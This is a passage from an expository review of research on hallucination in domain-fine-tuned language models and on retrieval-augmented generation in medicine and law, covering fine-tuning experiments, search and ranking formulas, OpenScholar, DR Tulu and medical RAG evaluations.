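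They also tested the habit explanation by inventing places and teaching the model which country each was in. Some of the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally new to the model, so a habit of giving unsupported answers should have done equal harm. With a million invented facts, the realistic names cost 39 points of accuracy on real places, while the codes cost no more than four. Names that were part code fell in between. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with old facts about similar names, and they express this as a product:

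push on an old fact = effect of the new answer × overlap between the two names' internal representations

When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names in similar ways.

This could be a problem in specialist fields, where new drugs and judgments often have names similar to those of older ones. That is a guess, though, because Kaplan and colleagues tested place names.

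The damage is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a second term to the training loss, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy of itself. With this method, called self-distillation, the model learned almost as many new facts as without it, and its forgetting of old ones fell from about 15 points to 2. LoRA and other methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. Developers who only want to teach a style of answering can train just the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. In tests of this approach, the model learned almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones.

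*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mix of facts matters as well as the number. The researchers invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model some of these facts before fine-tuning. When every fact of one kind in the fine-tuning data was new (every university, say), accuracy on that kind fell by more than half, and even a small number of such facts did harm. The model attended less to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding wording. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

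These experiments all focus on fine-tuning with short questions and answers. Continued pretraining on a field's literature repeats important facts many times, in different wordings and alongside related facts, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Scientific models against their general bases

SciFactCheck, the benchmark Abu Ahmad and colleagues used to compare scientific models with the general models they were built on, covers 500 concepts in each of five fields: engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social and behavioural sciences, and the arts and humanities. Most of the concepts came from highly cited survey papers. Each of the 2,500 prompts, one per concept, asked for 200 words of factual text and supplied no documents, so the models had to rely on their weights alone.

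The scientific models did worse overall than the general models. Their median share of supported claims on OpenFActScore was 0.632, against 0.667, and their median VeriScore was 0.600, against 0.647. On CiteVal, which measures whether references exist, their median was 0.000, against 0.182, so at least half of their answers had no valid reference.

The specialist models also worded their claims slightly more assertively than the general models. A program that rates how certain a sentence sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6, gave them a median of 4.869, against 4.837 for the general models. Yet they assigned lower probability to their own text, roughly 86% per token against 88%. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think the models learned the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it.

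All these differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of answers per group, even a tiny difference would be. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the scores' standard deviation, is a better measure of their size. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Here it was 0.15 for OpenFActScore, 0.13 for VeriScore, 0.22 for CiteVal and 0.36 for the probability measure. At 0.15, a randomly chosen answer from a general model would score higher than one from a scientific model only about 54% of the time.

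The results also vary by pair. The table gives average scores and lists the general model's score first. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran VeriScore on only three of the pairs to save money and time.

| General model → scientific model | OpenFActScore | VeriScore | CiteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.604 → 0.629 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.594 → 0.549 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
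| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | – | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | – | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | – | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | – | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.662 → 0.653 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

The fall in citation validity is the firmest finding because it occurred in every pair. But SciTulu 7B scored near zero partly because it failed to follow instructions. It often just copied the two example references in the prompt, which didn't count. On OpenFActScore, support for claims fell clearly in five pairs and stayed about the same in the two SciTulu pairs. OpenScholar did worse than its base on OpenFActScore but better on VeriScore. Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute the better score to OpenScholar's retrieval design, but this is doubtful because the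 test prompts supplied no documents.

The finding about confident wording is weaker than the group medians suggest. Only S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B both worded their claims more assertively than their bases and assigned their own text lower probability. The three largest scientific models (14B, 32B and 70B) assigned their own text higher probability than their bases did, and both SciLitLLM models worded their claims slightly less assertively.

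The training behind these models also differed too much for the study to identify a cause. SciTulu's developers fine-tuned it on a mix of scientific and general instructions, without continued pretraining. SciLitLLM's developers continued pretraining on billions of tokens from textbooks and journals, then fine-tuned on millions of instructions, and S1-Base's developers continued pretraining on 170 million papers. The two families with heavy continued pretraining lost the most support on OpenFActScore, which would be consistent with forgetting. But SciLitLLM 7B also wrote shorter paragraphs than its base model, averaging 112 words against 136, and VeriScore penalises short answers. OpenFActScore is also the measure that barely agreed with human judges in the pilot.

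The models are also old. The general ones date from 2023 to 2025, and four of the seven scientific ones have 8 billion weights or fewer. SciFactCheck is good evidence that scientific training doesn't reliably make a model more factual and often makes its references worse. It is weaker evidence that such training causes false statements, and it can't show what a current frontier model would gain or lose from the training.

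### Fine-tuning on electrocardiography

Ahrens and colleagues compared training with retrieval, using the literature on electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. They had a language model turn this literature into question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on them. They also gave unmodified copies of both models access to the same literature through retrieval, and added Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the comparison as a general commercial model.

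On 534 expert-checked multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned 70B model scored highest, at 88.2%. The 70B model with retrieval scored 86.5%, Claude 81.7% and the unmodified 70B model 81.5%. The smaller model gained more from fine-tuning, rising from 73.0% to 84.3%, though retrieval took it slightly higher, to 85.0%.

A cardiologist then wrote 50 new questions and graded the free-text answers. Ten asked for facts like those in the training data. Claude and the 8B model with retrieval answered all ten correctly, and the fine-tuned models gave no completely wrong answers. The other 40 were more complex and asked, for example, how different findings relate to each other. On these, Claude, both retrieval models and the unmodified 70B model were in the top group. The fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the models they started from and gave more answers that were completely wrong.

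The multiple-choice questions were close to the fine-tuned models' training data, because both came from the same literature and were written by a language model, but the cardiologist's questions were not. Ahrens and colleagues suspect that their training pairs were too simple and too alike, and more varied pairs might have helped. With one grader and 40 complex questions, small differences between the models mean little. Still, the multiple-choice scores alone would have made the fine-tuned 70B model look like the best choice for complex questions, although training had made it slightly worse at them.

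### Where domain training has helped

Some 2026 studies do find gains. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested the 4-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedGemma scored 53.3% and Gemma 3 46.4%. Retrieval made no significant difference to either. The 7-point gain is the net of 231 questions that only MedGemma got right and 144 that only Gemma 3 got right.

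The comparison favoured MedGemma, which limits what can be concluded from it about training in general. Google had trained MedGemma on other questions from MedQA, the exam collection used in the comparison. It had also trained the model on MedMCQA, whose answer explanations Buskila used as the search corpus, so retrieval may have had little left to add. Buskila notes that a more authoritative corpus or a larger model could change retrieval's result.

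Doll and colleagues offer better evidence on free-text answers. They trained eight Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text and tested each at 18 points during training. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, rated the answers more factual as training went on, and these ratings closely followed the models' accuracy on medical exam questions.

The models' style improved sooner than their knowledge. The judge's overall preference for the adapted models reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), since only six models had usable estimates of both. A model can sound like a specialist before it has learned the facts, so a developer who stops training once the answers sound right may stop too early. The problem looks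 worse in very small models. In *MedLLM* (2026), a model with 0.1 billion weights became much better at predicting medical text but scored only 27.9% on four-option exam questions, where guessing would give 25%.

The gains in German were uneven. When Doll and colleagues scored health conversations using criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models had improved. No medical professional checked the judge's ratings. Doll and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the best tool where factual precision matters most, and suggest combining it with retrieval.

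Domain-trained models also have to compete with newer general ones. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the updated 4B model scored 69.1% on MedQA, up from 64.4% for its predecessor. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size, scored 76.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model, 95.1%. On multiple-choice questions about images of tissue samples, however, MedGemma 1.5 scored 70.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 59.1% and Qwen3 VL 41.8%. General models have probably been trained on a lot of medical text but relatively few pathology slides, so domain training can add more for images.

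## Finding and using documents at the time of the question

A retrieval system leaves the model's weights alone and adds passages to its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and first form. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and connected a search component to BART, a text generator with 400 million weights. The search component picked a handful of passages for each question. BART calculated the probability of an answer given each passage in turn, and the system took a weighted sum over the passages:

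p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

An answer scored well if it was probable given the passages that best matched the question. Most systems today are simpler. They put all the chosen passages into one prompt, and the search program and the model often come from different developers.

### Choosing the corpus and cutting it into passages

Suppose a nurse asks such a system, "Can a patient on warfarin take ibuprofen?" The system can find only what the operator put in the corpus. A small corpus might hold the NHS page on warfarin, the Scottish dental guidance, the American ibuprofen labels and some journal articles. If the operator left out the NHS page, the advice on paracetamol may be missing, and no later step can retrieve it.

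*Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader medical corpus built from research abstracts, full articles, textbooks and 35,733 clinical guidelines. The system takes ten passages from each of the four collections, then chooses the best ten overall, so the huge collection of abstracts can't crowd out the textbooks at the first stage.

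A program then cuts the documents into passages. Short passages match a question precisely but lose surrounding conditions and exceptions, which long passages keep along with more irrelevant text. Jeong and colleagues used passages of 128 words, each repeating the last 32 words of the one before. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tried passages of 1,024 to 8,192 characters on *CanLegalRAGBench*, a benchmark of 532 questions on Canadian case law. The longer passages generally did better, probably because they kept more of the legal context.

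Overlap helps with the ibuprofen prescription label, where the warning about bleeding comes just after a reassuring sentence on clotting times. If a cut falls between them, the next passage repeats the end of the reassuring sentence and continues into the warning. But the passage that stops at the reassuring sentence is still in the index, and the search may return only that one.

### Scoring passages by keywords

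BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Sunil and colleagues give it in this form:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

The sum runs over the words t that appear in both the question and the passage. f(t) is the number of times t occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, and L_avg is the average passage length in the corpus. Operators choose k₁ and b, often about 1.2 and 0.75.

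IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A simple version is the logarithm of the number of passages divided by the number that contain the word. If "warfarin" occurs in 2,000 of a million passages, its IDF is 6.2. If "patient" occurs in 400,000, its IDF is 0.9, so a match on "warfarin" counts nearly seven times as much.

The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and length. In a passage of average length, one mention of "warfarin" multiplies its IDF by 1.0, two mentions by 1.4 and ten by 2.0, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2. In a passage twice as long as the average, a single mention multiplies the IDF by only 0.7.

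BM25 is fast and its scores are easy to explain, but it doesn't match synonyms. If a question contains the word "warfarin", that word adds nothing to the score of a passage that only warns people on a "blood thinner".

### Scoring passages by meaning

An embedding model can match the two phrases. It turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its developers train it so that a question and a passage that answers it get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

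cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. For q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 0.96. For q and (−4, 3), the similarity is 0. The system computes the passages' vectors in advance, so for each question it only has to compute one new vector and look for the passage vectors most similar to it.

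The same flexibility causes errors with names. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that a search for the gene MAP3K3 with MedCPT, their biomedical search model, also returned articles that mentioned only MAP3K7. BM25 treats those as different words, so Jin and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of search.

### Merging and reranking

BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them together makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher introduced in 2009, uses only each passage's position in each list:

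score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose the prescription label's passage on warfarin ranks first by keywords and fourth by embeddings, while the NHS passage ranks second in both lists. The label's passage scores 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320, and the NHS passage ranks above it with 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323. Without the constant 60, the label's passage would rank higher, with a score of 1.25 against 1.

The constant gives agreement between the lists more weight than a top place in one. A passage ranked 61st in both lists beats one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other. This works well if both searches are good, but a poor search can push down the other's best results. In the Canadian benchmark, BM25's top ten results included only 19% of the decisions that legal annotators had relied on, against 46% for the best system, and Zhao and colleagues found that merging did worse than embeddings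 alone.

Reranking reorders the top passages from the first search. The first search encodes the question and the passages separately, while a reranker processes the question together with each passage. This means it can distinguish a passage about taking ibuprofen with warfarin from one that merely mentions both drugs. It's too slow to run on millions of passages, so systems usually apply it to the top hundred or so.

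A reranker, which reorders the passages found by a first search, can matter more than the first search itself. On five biomedical search tests, scored from 0 to 1, MedCPT's first-stage search averaged 0.443, slightly below BM25's 0.454. Adding MedCPT's reranker raised its average to 0.510, and BM25 with a general-purpose reranker came close, at 0.497. However, a reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

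### From passages to a cited answer

A program then assembles the prompt, which typically contains an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them, the numbered passages with their sources, and the question. For the nurse, passage 1 might be the NHS advice on painkillers, passage 2 the Scottish explanation of how NSAIDs cause bleeding, and passage 3 the American label.

A good answer would be that the patient should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees (passage 1), that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (passage 2), and that paracetamol is the usual alternative (passage 1). The program turns the passage numbers into links.

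A program can easily check that a citation number matches a passage in the prompt, which nearly rules out invented sources. But the model generates the citation along with the rest of the text, so the cited passage may not support the sentence next to it. The model may also take the answer from its weights. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps when only the answer matters, but a citation attached to such an answer would be misleading.

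### Measuring the search

To find out whether a bad answer came from the search or from the model, evaluators measure the search separately. Three measures are useful here, each computed on the top k passages:

precision at k = relevant passages in the top k / k

miss rate at k = questions with no relevant passage in the top k / all questions

coverage at k = required facts that the top k passages support / all required facts

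Suppose a full answer to the nurse needs four facts: that the patient should not take ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement, that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, that paracetamol is the usual alternative, and that too much paracetamol may also slow clotting. The search returns five passages, three of them relevant. All three describe the bleeding risk, and one also says that the patient should ask a doctor. Precision at 5 is 3/5, or 60%. Coverage is 2/4, or 50%, because none of the passages mentions paracetamol. If the evaluators ask 20 questions and the search returns nothing relevant for three of them, the miss rate is 15%. The nurse's question doesn't count as a miss, even though the passages lack half of the facts.

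Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, tested 15 search methods on 53,617 medical case reports. They based each of their 639 questions on one report, but changed details such as the patient's age or added unrelated illnesses so that the question would not simply repeat the report. Only that report counted as correct, and most methods ranked it first less than half the time.

Such scores also depend on how completely people have labelled the relevant documents. Many judgments may support the same point of law, and a lawyer needs only some of them. When legal experts re-examined the results for 30 of the Canadian questions, they accepted a fair number of decisions that the benchmark had counted as wrong. The systems' scores for ranking relevant decisions near the top rose substantially. But recall, the share of all relevant decisions that a system found, fell for most systems,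 because the newly accepted decisions also increased the number each system should have found.

### Why a similar passage may not be evidence

Both kinds of search measure how closely a passage resembles the question, but a passage is evidence for an answer only if a reader who didn't know the answer could work it out from the passage. For example, a passage on the bleeding risk with diclofenac closely resembles the nurse's question because it shares the words "warfarin", "bleeding" and "painkiller", and because diclofenac, like ibuprofen, is an NSAID. But the Danish study of people on anticoagulants found a much higher risk with diclofenac than with ibuprofen, so using the diclofenac figure for ibuprofen would give a wrong answer.

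In a legal example from the Canadian benchmark, a user asks what can happen to an ex-partner who keeps coming back into the house, even after the police have been involved. Two of the search systems returned a decision in which police entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both the question and the decision involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the decision the police were the ones who entered, and the case is about the suspect's rights.

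Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, try to deal with this in medicine by searching for one condition and against another. A language model first writes a description of the likely diagnosis, H⁺, and one of the condition that a doctor might most easily confuse with it, H⁻. Each passage d then gets the score

S(d) = similarity(d, H⁺) − λ × similarity(d, H⁻)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. When the two descriptions are nearly alike, subtracting one removes useful evidence for the other, so a later version shrinks λ as they become more similar. In 587 cases, the method led to a right answer where a search using only hypothetical answers did not, and in 85% of those the two searches had no passage in common among their top five. The method did find different evidence, rather than merely reorder the same passages.

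The weakness is that a 72-billion-parameter model is given the multiple-choice options and guesses the diagnosis before the search begins. If the guess is wrong, the formula will steer the search away from the right condition. The results also may not carry over to ordinary use, because a nurse's question comes without options.

### What medicine and law need from a search

General search models learn from general text, which rarely contains queries like "INR monitoring NSAID". PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, records what people search for and which results they open. Jin and colleagues used three years of these logs to train MedCPT. They removed searches for authors and journals, then paired the remaining 87 million distinct queries with the articles users had clicked on, which gave 255 million pairs.

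During training, the program takes a batch of these pairs and treats every other article in the batch as irrelevant to a query. The loss falls as the query's vector moves closer to the clicked article's vector than to the others:

loss = −log [ exp(q · d⁺) / Σ exp(q · d) ]

Here d⁺ is the clicked article and the sum runs over all the articles in the batch. Random articles are easy to tell apart from the clicked one, so Jin and colleagues trained the reranker on harder examples. They used 18.3 million pairs from longer queries, along with articles that the first stage had ranked highly but users had not clicked. The combined system, with 330 million weights, beat a general OpenAI search model with 175 billion on two of the three tests with results for both, one of them narrowly.

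Specialised search models don't always outperform general ones. In Lee and colleagues' test on case reports, the best retriever was BGE, a general-purpose model, and on Canadian law a specialist legal embedding model did slightly worse than general ones from Google and Alibaba. Newer general search models may have caught up with specialist ones, as general language models have.

With basic search, Canadian questions written in a lawyer's style always got better results than those written in a layperson's style. The people who most need a plain explanation may therefore get worse evidence.

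Relevance also depends on dates and places, which ranking by resemblance handles badly. Zhao and colleagues added a sentence giving the user's province to the question, but an embedding model treats that as more words to match. If each document is tagged with its jurisdiction, a stricter filter can remove everything from elsewhere before scoring. For a nurse in Leeds, it would remove the American label, which has milder wording.

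Filtering by date is harder to get right. A filter that dropped every page past its review date would drop the NHS page on warfarin, the best source for the nurse's question. Keeping the page and displaying its date may be better. In law, operators often have to keep superseded versions of statutes, because a court may need the one that applied when the events took place.

A date filter also wouldn't have prevented Lexis+ AI's mistake on abortion, because the decision it linked to still stands. Catching such a mistake requires a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each case, and a way to follow its warnings to other decisions that rely on the same test. Zhao and colleagues largely left dates and the rank of courts out of their evaluation, so a system could score well on their benchmark by finding a relevant case that no longer has authority.

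An early experiment shows how much a system's answers depend on having current documents. Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. Using Wikipedia from 2016, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Switching to the 2018 version, without any retraining, raised its accuracy on the 2018 leaders to 68%.

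### Training a model to use passages

Even a good search returns some distractors, passages that look relevant but don't help. In 2024, Zhang, Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), an early method for training a specialist model to cope with them. A typical training example contains a question, a passage with the answer, several distractors, and a target answer that quotes the useful passage and reasons from it. Because the loss covers the quotation as well as the conclusion, the model learns to pick out the useful passage.

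Some training examples omit the useful passage but keep the correct answer as the target. This encourages the model to learn the field's facts as well as look them up, which suits a fixed collection of documents. It also trains the model to answer when the passages contain no evidence, which could be a problem in medicine or law.

OpenScholar, the most developed example of a specialist model built around retrieval, is designed to answer questions about scientific literature (Asai, He and colleagues, *OpenScholar*, 2024). Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, built it with the University of Washington. *Nature* published the work in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

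The system's corpus holds 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words, each with the paper's title attached. The system searches this corpus with embeddings, and also queries the Semantic Scholar database and a web search engine restricted to academic sites. A reranker then chooses the final passages. It takes no more than three from any paper and gives some weight to citations, which probably favours established papers over new ones.

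The model drafts an answer with citations, then writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as that results from a particular type of task are missing. If a comment requires more evidence, the system searches again. After revising the draft, the model checks whether statements that need a citation have one and adds any that are missing. It does not delete statements that it can't support.

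Asai and colleagues used this slow process to train a smaller model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote questions based on 10,000 abstracts and answered them using the whole pipeline. The researchers kept only the answers that the same model rated highly. In about a fifth of cases, it rated the first draft higher than the revised one. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the drafts, comments and revisions, mixed with general instructions.

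The table shows results on 100 computer science questions. Plain retrieval means one search of the same corpus followed by one answer. Citation F1 combines the share of statements with adequate citations and the share of citations that support their statement.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain retrieval | 46.7 | 26.1 |
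| OpenScholar 8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |

PaperQA2 is another literature system, built on GPT-4o. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the published paper, reports that OpenScholar's correctness was 6.1% above GPT-4o's and 5.5% above PaperQA2's. These figures match the point differences in the table between OpenScholar 8B and the other two systems. The abstract of the 2024 preprint gives 5% and 7%, which don't match the table.

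The "Correctness" score in the first column measures more than correctness. A model judge based 60% of the score on whether the answer contained the points that experts had listed, and 40% on general qualities that included length and citations. A model without usable citations loses marks even if its answer is entirely true, so some of OpenScholar's lead comes from form rather than content.

Without retrieval, 79% of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95% of those it cited in biomedicine did not exist. All the papers OpenScholar 8B cited existed. But its citation F1 is below 50, which means many citations were missing, were unnecessary or did not support the sentence. This measure is somewhat strict because it checks each sentence alone and ignores a citation in the next one.

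Removing one part at a time showed what each contributed. OpenScholar 8B's citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 without the reranker, and to 42.3 when the untrained Llama model replaced the trained one. Removing the self-criticism raised it slightly, to 50.2, but lowered the GPT-4o version's score. Training also made the small model better at ignoring distractors. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B got worse when it received more than ten passages, while the trained one maintained its performance with 20.

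Scientists compared the models' answers with ones that other experts had spent nearly an hour writing. They preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for OpenScholar 8B, 70% for the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar, and 32% for GPT-4o without retrieval. The OpenScholar answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which may have helped. But when the researchers cut the GPT-4o version's answers to roughly human length for 50 questions, the shortened answers still won or tied 75% of the time. The scientists complained that some cited papers were outdated or less relevant than better-known work. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how OpenScholar would do against a current model with search.

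### Searching more than once

A system that searches only once has to find everything the answer needs with one query. If a search on the nurse's question returns documents about the bleeding risk but nothing on paracetamol, a system that can search again might look for "painkiller safe with warfarin", find the NHS advice, and then look up the dose limit.

The simplest version repeats a fixed loop of drafting an answer, adding the draft to the query and searching again. This loop was part of the best-scoring system in the Canadian legal benchmark. It also narrowed the gap between lay and expert questions, probably because the drafts contained legal terms that the layperson hadn't used. However, a wrong draft may bring back passages that support it.

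An agent makes more of the decisions itself. In DR Tulu, which Ai2 describes as an extension of OpenScholar's approach, an 8-billion-weight model chooses at each step whether to reason, search or answer. It also chooses between a web search, a page reader and a search of scientific papers. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) limited the model to ten tool calls per question. In tests on scientific literature, it used the paper search 90% of the time, and on general topics it relied more on the web.

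With these tools alone, the untrained base model, Qwen3 8B, averaged 31.9 on four tests of long answers, below the 36.5 it scored with a single search. The same tools raised its average on short factual questions from 26.8 to 47.5. This suggests the base model could find isolated facts by searching repeatedly, but was worse at turning what it found into a full answer.

Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 16,000 examples of searching and answering, most of them from GPT-5, which raised the long-answer average to 53.9. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and another model kept revising the list based on the latest searches and answers. Some of the new criteria penalised tricks, such as copying passages word for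 word to get a better citation score. The final model averaged 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, and cost about a thousandth as much per question.

Repeated search also complicates measurement because there is no longer one list of k passages. The agent may retrieve the decisive passage in its second search but leave it out of the answer after its sixth, and evaluators must decide whether the search or the model failed. They also need the full record of searches to trace an error, because an early mistake can affect every later query.

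Success on general research tasks may not transfer to a specialist field. When Lee and colleagues gave DR Tulu their collection of case reports to search, it answered only 19.9% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research answered 53.5%. GPT-5.2, given five reports from a single search, reached about 82%. The search method does not explain all of the gap between GPT-5.2 and DR Tulu, because GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model. But ordinary o4-mini with a single search was one of the two best models in the test and scored well above its deep research version. The marking may explain part of the deep research systems' lower scores, since an answer counted as correct only if it put the right procedure first, and research agents tend to write reports that cover several options.

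## Whether retrieval reduces unsupported answers in medicine and law

Developers add retrieval because they expect it to reduce unsupported answers. Researchers have compared models with and without retrieval in medicine and law, and their results range from large improvements to small declines.

### The argument for retrieval

The case for retrieval has six premises:

1. The model lacks the fact, or cannot reliably reproduce it from its weights.
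2. The corpus contains the fact.
3. The search finds it.
4. The model uses it in the answer.
5. The source is right and applies to the case in hand.
6. The question is sound.

Retrieval may not improve the answer when a nurse asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen. A strong model may already know about the bleeding risk, so retrieval adds little. The operator may have left the relevant NHS page out of the corpus, the page may be out of date, or the search may return a passage on diclofenac instead. The model may also quote the dose on a label and skip the warning. The nurse might instead ask for a dose, wrongly assuming that ibuprofen does not affect bleeding.

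If each premise held for 90% of questions, independently of the others, all six would hold for only 53%. Some of the other 47% would still get good answers, because a model that knows the fact can answer correctly even when the search fails. But such a model has little to gain from the search, and irrelevant passages may mislead it. A fair test therefore compares the same model with and without retrieval.

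### What the search finds and what the model does with it

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, compared answers with and without retrieval and also checked the intermediate steps. They started with 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question both ways, which gave 800 answers. The researchers have since revised the study to include newer models.

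The corpus held 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, a clinical reference work called StatPearls, and guidelines from nine organisations. MedCPT, a biomedical search model, searched it using the question as written, and the answering model received the top 16 passages. The researchers surveyed 35 published studies and then chose this set-up to resemble what medical developers commonly build.

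To grade the results, the researchers broke the expert answers into 1,924 "must-have statements", the facts essential to an adequate answer. Eighteen annotators made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students checked whether each passage supported each must-have statement (30,784 judgments) and which passages the models' references came from (26,032). Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the statements in the answers were factual (15,970) and whether the answers contained the must-have statements (7,696). They did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval.

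Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported any part of a must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was 53.6% for the patients' questions but 27.8% for the exam-style cases, possibly because a case description lists many findings and the passage that would settle the diagnosis may not resemble any of them.

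These figures alone don't show whether the corpus lacked the evidence or the search failed to find it. However, a better search method later raised coverage with the same corpus, so the corpus probably contained some of the evidence that the earlier search missed.

The models also made poor use of the relevant passages they received. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of them and Llama 27.4%, and more than half of the passages each model cited were irrelevant. Some references matched no passage, including 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a subset of these and could not confirm the existence of 77.2%. If that subset was typical, about a quarter of Llama's references were unverifiable, even though the model had 16 real sources in its prompt. The same calculation gives between 1% and 2% for GPT-4o.

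With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of answers that included every must-have statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

GPT-4o's six-point drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the margin of error is about nine points, so the drop could be due to chance. Comparing the answers question by question might narrow that margin. The annotators also agreed only moderately on factuality (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51). The result is good evidence that this common form of retrieval did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

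The next comparison suggests how retrieval could make an answer worse. Kim and colleagues grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to the evidence for them, then measured how completely the same model covered them with and without retrieval.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
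| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the search missed the evidence, Llama left out facts that it had included when answering without retrieved passages. It seems to have limited its answers to what the passages contained. For the nurse's question, a model might mention paracetamol when answering without passages, but omit it when given five passages about bleeding.

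Irrelevant passages also made false statements more common. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were factual, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% compared with 95.2%. In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study examined how the body processes the drug, not which dose was safe. In another case, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

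### An improved pipeline and nine models

The researchers then tried to fix both faults. To improve the search, they had the model first answer the question without retrieval, then used its reasoning and answer as the query instead of the question. The reasoning often resembles the useful passages more closely than the question does, because it may include a diagnosis or drug that the question only implies.

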